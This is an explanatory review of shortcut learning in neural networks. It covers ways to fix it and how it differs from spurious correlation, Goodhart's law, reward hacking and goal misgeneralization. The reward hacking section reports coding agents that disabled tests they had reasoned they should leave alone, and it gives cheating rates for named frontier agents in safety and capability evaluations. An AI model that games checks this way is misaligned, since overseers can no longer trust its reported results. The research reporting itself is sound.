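Changing the data is the most direct approach, but someone must know or guess which cue to change. Geirhos and colleagues already suspected texture, so they trained networks on repainted ImageNet pictures, which reduced the networks' reliance on it. Alavi (2026) shows in *Peel, Don't Whack* that fixing one shortcut can make a network worse on some examples. Suppose the core feature adds 3 points of support for the right answer, while shortcut A adds or subtracts 4 and shortcut B adds or subtracts 2. When A misleads and B helps, the total is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the network is right. Editing the data so that the network ignores B leaves 3 − 4 = −1, and the network is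 now wrong. Removing A instead would have kept the network right even when B misleads, because the core feature outweighs B.

Automatic editing can change the object along with the background while keeping the old label. In Alavi's simulation with otherwise noise-free data, one such mistake among 1,000 examples eventually reduced accuracy on the worst-off group to zero, though penalising large weights restored some tolerance to these mistakes. Alavi's method looks for possible shortcuts in the network's own mistakes. On Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a benchmark with two shortcuts, it beat methods that use group labels when given a library that contained the right edits. With automatically generated edits, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did less well than with exact edits.

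In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues proposed Group DRO, a training method that aims to reduce error on the worst-performing group by giving more weight to groups with high error. It groups examples by both label and shortcut, so waterbirds on land form one group. This keeps pushing the network to learn more than the shortcut, but it requires a group label for every training example. The method also needs safeguards such as early stopping, because a network can reduce its error on a small group by memorising the examples.

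Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only the network's last layer, using a smaller set with equal numbers from each group. They assume the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. If gradient starvation has kept the network from learning that feature, a new last layer cannot use it. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit comes mainly from the new set's better group balance. Retraining on data as unbalanced as the original brought no significant gain. Methods that appear to work without group labels mostly balance the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples the network gets wrong.

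Both methods perform poorly when exceptions are scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared them with counterfactual distillation, which alters images until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group for three of the study's nine tests.

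| Task and shortcut | Images in smallest training group | Uncorrected | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 8 | 1.8% | 50.3% | 4.8% | 88.3% |
| Smiling faces; watermark | 8 | 7.3% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 51.2% |
| Medical images of follicles; follicle size | 93 | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two older methods. Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, and they retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen. Counterfactual distillation also had a very good teacher, a model trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. But counterfactual distillation needs no group labels, which is an advantage because an automatic labelling tool failed to produce usable ones in four of the nine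 tests.

Designers who don't know the shortcut may still know which parts of the input the network should use. For *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had people mark the relevant parts of robot videos, such as the gripper and the object it handles. They trained a small model to predict these regions and used its predictions to guide the robot model's attention during training. On a simulated coffee-making task with unfamiliar objects on the table, this raised one leading robot model's success rate from 58% to 85%. The rate rose only from 90% to 92% on the familiar version, so an ordinary i.i.d. test would have missed most of the benefit.

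Geirhos and colleagues warn that a larger dataset alone rarely removes shortcut opportunities. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains when more data should help. It treats learning as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to record its errors. If a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves a tenth of a bit per example, it gives a shorter total description once there are more than 10,000 examples. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, however, the grass rule makes no errors on cows, and more photographs of the same kind won't lead the network to replace it. More varied photographs could, but someone has to know which kinds of variety are missing. Kasetty and colleagues also find that more data can sometimes do harm by leading the network to learn a complex cue that is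 itself unreliable.

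## How shortcuts differ from spurious correlations, Goodhart's law and goal misgeneralization

A standard example of a network learning the wrong rule, classifying cows and camels, helps separate shortcut learning from four ideas that people often confuse with it. Suppose a collection of photographs has equal numbers of each animal, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The designers split it at random into a training set and an i.i.d. test set. The network could learn a rule based only on the background, labeling grass "cow" and sand "camel". Or it could learn a rule based on the animal's shape, which is right 90% of the time on any background, because some animals are far away or half hidden.

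| Decision rule | I.i.d. test | Random backgrounds | Pairing reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the two rules make their mistakes independently, the background rule is correct in about two thirds of the training photographs where they disagree. Training would therefore favour the background rule even in a network with no bias towards available features.

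### Spurious correlation

A spurious correlation, such as the one between grass and cows in a set of photographs, is a property of the data, while a shortcut is a rule that a particular network has learned. If one network learns to identify cows by the grass behind them and another by their shape, both have trained on the same correlation, but only the first uses a shortcut.

Many authors treat shortcuts and spurious correlations as the same thing. Hermann and colleagues say that "spurious" and "shortcut" are largely synonymous in the literature, though "spurious" often suggests a badly built dataset and "shortcut" a feature that models easily learn to rely on. Li and colleagues introduce shortcuts as spurious correlations in the data, but their formal definition depends on a model's answers, so a feature can be a shortcut for one model and not for another.

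Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, explicitly distinguish spurious features from shortcut learning. They call a feature spurious if it adds information about the label, beyond what the core feature gives, during training but not during deployment. Shortcut learning means that a model relies on such a feature. This definition fits a test that shows cows on random backgrounds, but it leaves out some obvious cases. If the test instead swaps the backgrounds of cows and camels, grass still carries extra information, because it now predicts a camel. The background therefore doesn't count as spurious in the test where relying on it does the most harm. The stars and moons example doesn't qualify either, because shape alone determines the label and location adds nothing during training, yet the network relied on location.

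Texture is a harder case, because a network that relies on it alone is using a shortcut but not a spurious correlation, at least in the ordinary sense of the term. A cow has the same hide on a beach as in a pasture, so the link between hide and cow doesn't depend on where the photographs were taken. Geirhos and colleagues grant that texture is a real attribute, but "only one of many attributes that define an object". A network that used nothing else would fail on a cow silhouetted against the sunset. If we called texture spurious because it fails on silhouettes, "spurious" would only mean that the rule failed, and it couldn't also explain why.

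Even specialists use "spurious" in several ways. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it comes from chance or a common cause and neither thing causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, analysed 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. More often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it doesn't hold on new data (44% of papers), is irrelevant to the task (36%), is harmful (28%) or isn't one that a person would use (18%). These percentages overlap because a paper could give more than one reason.

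Grass is a spurious sign of a cow in most of these senses. Texture is clearly relevant to what a cow is, and Bell and Wang classify the objection to relying on it as one about human-likeness. A correlation can also be spurious in one sense but not in another. Tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, and a model could use one to predict the other reasonably well.

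Bell and Wang conclude that properties of the data itself rarely make a correlation spurious. Correlations in the data are still distinct from the rules a model learns, but whether a correlation is spurious or a rule is a shortcut depends on what the model is for.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That paper counts overfitting as an instance, along with many uses of accuracy scores in machine learning. Shortcuts seem to belong on the list too. Designers who keep the model with the best i.i.d. score will choose the background rule, gaining 5 percentage points on that test and losing 40 on random backgrounds. The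 argument that this is Goodhart's law has four premises:

1. The designers want a model that tells cows from camels wherever the animals stand.
2. They can't measure this directly, so they use the i.i.d. score as a proxy.
3. The proxy tracks the goal over much of its range. Replacing a model that guesses with the shape rule raises both from 50% to 90%.
4. Selecting harder for the proxy breaks the link. Raising the i.i.d. score from 90% to 95% lowers accuracy on random backgrounds from 90% to 50%.

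Geirhos and colleagues nearly state the second premise when they write that a dataset is useful only as long as it is a good proxy for the ability of interest. The fourth premise needs an explanation of how the link between a proxy and its target breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

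Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Similarly, if designers try a thousand models on a small test set, part of the best model's score will be due to luck. This variant fits shortcuts poorly, because a larger test set would reduce the luck, but the background rule would still score 95%.

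Extremal Goodhart fits better. In this version of Goodhart's law, selection pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention out-of-sample prediction in machine learning as a form of it. Whether it applies to the cow example depends on what the designers are selecting. They select among models, and this leads them to one whose high score no longer reflects an ability to recognise animals. But they don't select the photographs the model fails on, such as those of cows on beaches, to get a high score.

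Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't improve the goal, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a case that begins with a shortcut. A reward model, which is a network that learns to score another model's answers, may learn to score by length if informative answers tend to be both longer and better. The other model then learns to write longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a drone that earns a point whenever the background classifier reports a cow could learn to photograph empty meadows. The Goodhart effect appears when the drone learns to exploit the classifier's shortcut.

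Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. Ordinary training of a classifier involves no such agent, but one could exploit a shortcut the classifier has learned. For example, if the classifier identifies cattle by the grass in the background, a trader who wanted camels registered as cattle could photograph them on a lawn.

Shortcut learning arguably doesn't fit Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect, in which "optimization causes a collapse" of the relationship between goal and proxy. Choosing a classifier doesn't change where cows stand, so the background rule still scores 95% on photographs like the original ones, however hard the designers select for it. Its accuracy falls only when the photographs change, and it would fall just as much for a handwritten rule, "green means cow", that nobody had optimised. By contrast, in a possibly legendary story,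 British authorities in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them, so the bounty itself broke the link between dead cobras and fewer cobras.

The objection is right about why the rule fails, but it leaves out how the designers came to use it. If they wanted a model for beaches and deserts, the i.i.d. score was a flawed proxy from the start, and selecting for it picked the model that benefited most from the flaw, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. If they only wanted to sort photographs like the ones they had, they chose the better model, and a later change in the photographs is a different problem.

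### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as shortcut learning. Their example is a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it would never lose.

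The Tetris player doesn't fit the definition of a shortcut well. The background rule is mostly correct on the training photographs, and its weakness shows when the photographs change. Pausing is the wrong way to play Tetris from the first game, which is clear without an o.o.d. test, even though it would avoid defeat in that game forever. The designers need a better reward, because the current one treats not losing as success. More varied games wouldn't help much. The drone over the empty meadow also has a bad reward, but in its case the cause is another model's shortcut.

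Shortcut learning also differs from cheating by an agent that has learned how it is supposed to do a task. A network that identifies cows by their background may never have learned to recognise a cow's shape. However, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found coding agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then disabled it. These agents had evidently learned the intended method, so showing them more examples of it may not help.

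An agent's written reasoning may not show what caused its action. A more direct check is to forbid the exploit and see whether the agent solves the task properly. If it does, it had the ability and didn't use it, but if it fails, the exploit may have been its only way to get a good score. Efroni's benchmark allows such comparisons because it plants detectable exploits in coding tasks and varies how much information about them the prompt includes.

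Current agents differ widely in how often they cheat. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the other agents' rates from the same tests, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This spread suggests that developers can prevent most cheating of the kind tested, but the rates don't show how many of the agents knew what they were supposed to do.

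Cheating also distorts measurements of ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited a loophole. Morgan's Canon is a rule of caution for the same reason, but a model that cheats may also have the ability to do the task properly.

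### Goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues define the term as competent pursuit of an undesired goal that gave good results in training but gives bad results in new situations. It can occur even when the reward is entirely correct, which is the main difference from the Tetris case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls a faulty training objective "goal misspecification" and notes that one system can have both problems.

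*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end, still dealing competently with the obstacles.

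A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent can pick up many coins by accident on its way right, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

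Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Rohin Shah's team scattered the training coins over only the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere. Such exceptions favour the intended rule only if it does better than the shortcut overall. Going for the coin can earn the reward in every level, so a little variety helped. In the cow example, 5% of the photographs are exceptions, but training still favours the background rule because the shape rule is right only 90% of the time.

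"Go right" clearly fits the definition of a shortcut. It is less clear that it is a goal. A system that moves right and jumps when something is in the way hardly needs a goal, any more than a wind-up toy does. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares two explanations of a run τ, the sequence of states and actions:

- *p*ₐgt(τ) is the probability of the run if the system is an agent pursuing some reward, averaged over possible rewards.
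- *p*dev(τ) is its probability if the system is a device following some fixed policy, averaged over possible policies.

Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the system earns little reward in the new environment and *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) is on average greater than *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ). The researchers calculated these quantities in a small grid world. For CoinRun they relied on behavioural experiments, which suggested that the agent had learned to "move right" rather than "move to the wall". The formal test also depends on the prior probability of each reward and each device, and a device as simple as "move right" may deserve a high prior probability.

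Mazes give better evidence than CoinRun that an agent has learned a goal rather than a habit. CoinRun levels run from left to right, so a habit of moving right and a goal of reaching the end mostly produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still found its way to that corner. Getting through a maze often means moving away from the destination for a while, so an agent with only a habit of moving up and right would get stuck at the first dead end. The rule the agent learned is still a shortcut, and it uses location much as the stars and moons network did.

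In another game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, and it needed keys to open them. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Keys really do help to open chests, so this learned goal didn't come from a spurious correlation in the statistical sense.

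Robots can make a similar mistake. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. For training, they filmed each of two simulated tasks from its own angle, so the image alone was enough to identify the task. When they swapped the angles, a model called π0 went from succeeding in 70% of runs to succeeding in none. In 99% of the swapped runs, it reached for the other task's bowl.

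SmolVLA, a smaller model trained on the same demonstrations, completed only 10% of the swapped runs but never went for the wrong bowl. π0 had a similar success rate, but it followed the camera angle to the wrong task, while SmolVLA mostly failed to complete the right one. The comparison also shows that the correlation in the data doesn't determine which rule a network learns.

In an experiment on a real robot, the researchers paired one cup colour and background with placing the cup on the left, and another colour and background with placing it on the right. A variant of SmolVLA succeeded every time with these familiar combinations. When the instruction conflicted with the scene, it always placed the cup on the side paired with the scene. The ordinary SmolVLA took this shortcut in 27.5% of such runs.

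These robots may not have goals in the sense that the maze agent seems to. They might simply use the image to select one of two practised movements, much as a cow classifier uses an image to select a label. Moving the wrong bowl while the robot is reaching for it would help distinguish these possibilities. A robot pursuing the wrong goal would follow the bowl, whereas one replaying a movement would close its gripper where the bowl had been.

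The right repair depends on whether a system fails because it lacks skill or because it has learned the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that giving a planning system a better model of its surroundings should reduce failures of skill, but can make a wrong goal more harmful because the system then pursues it more competently.
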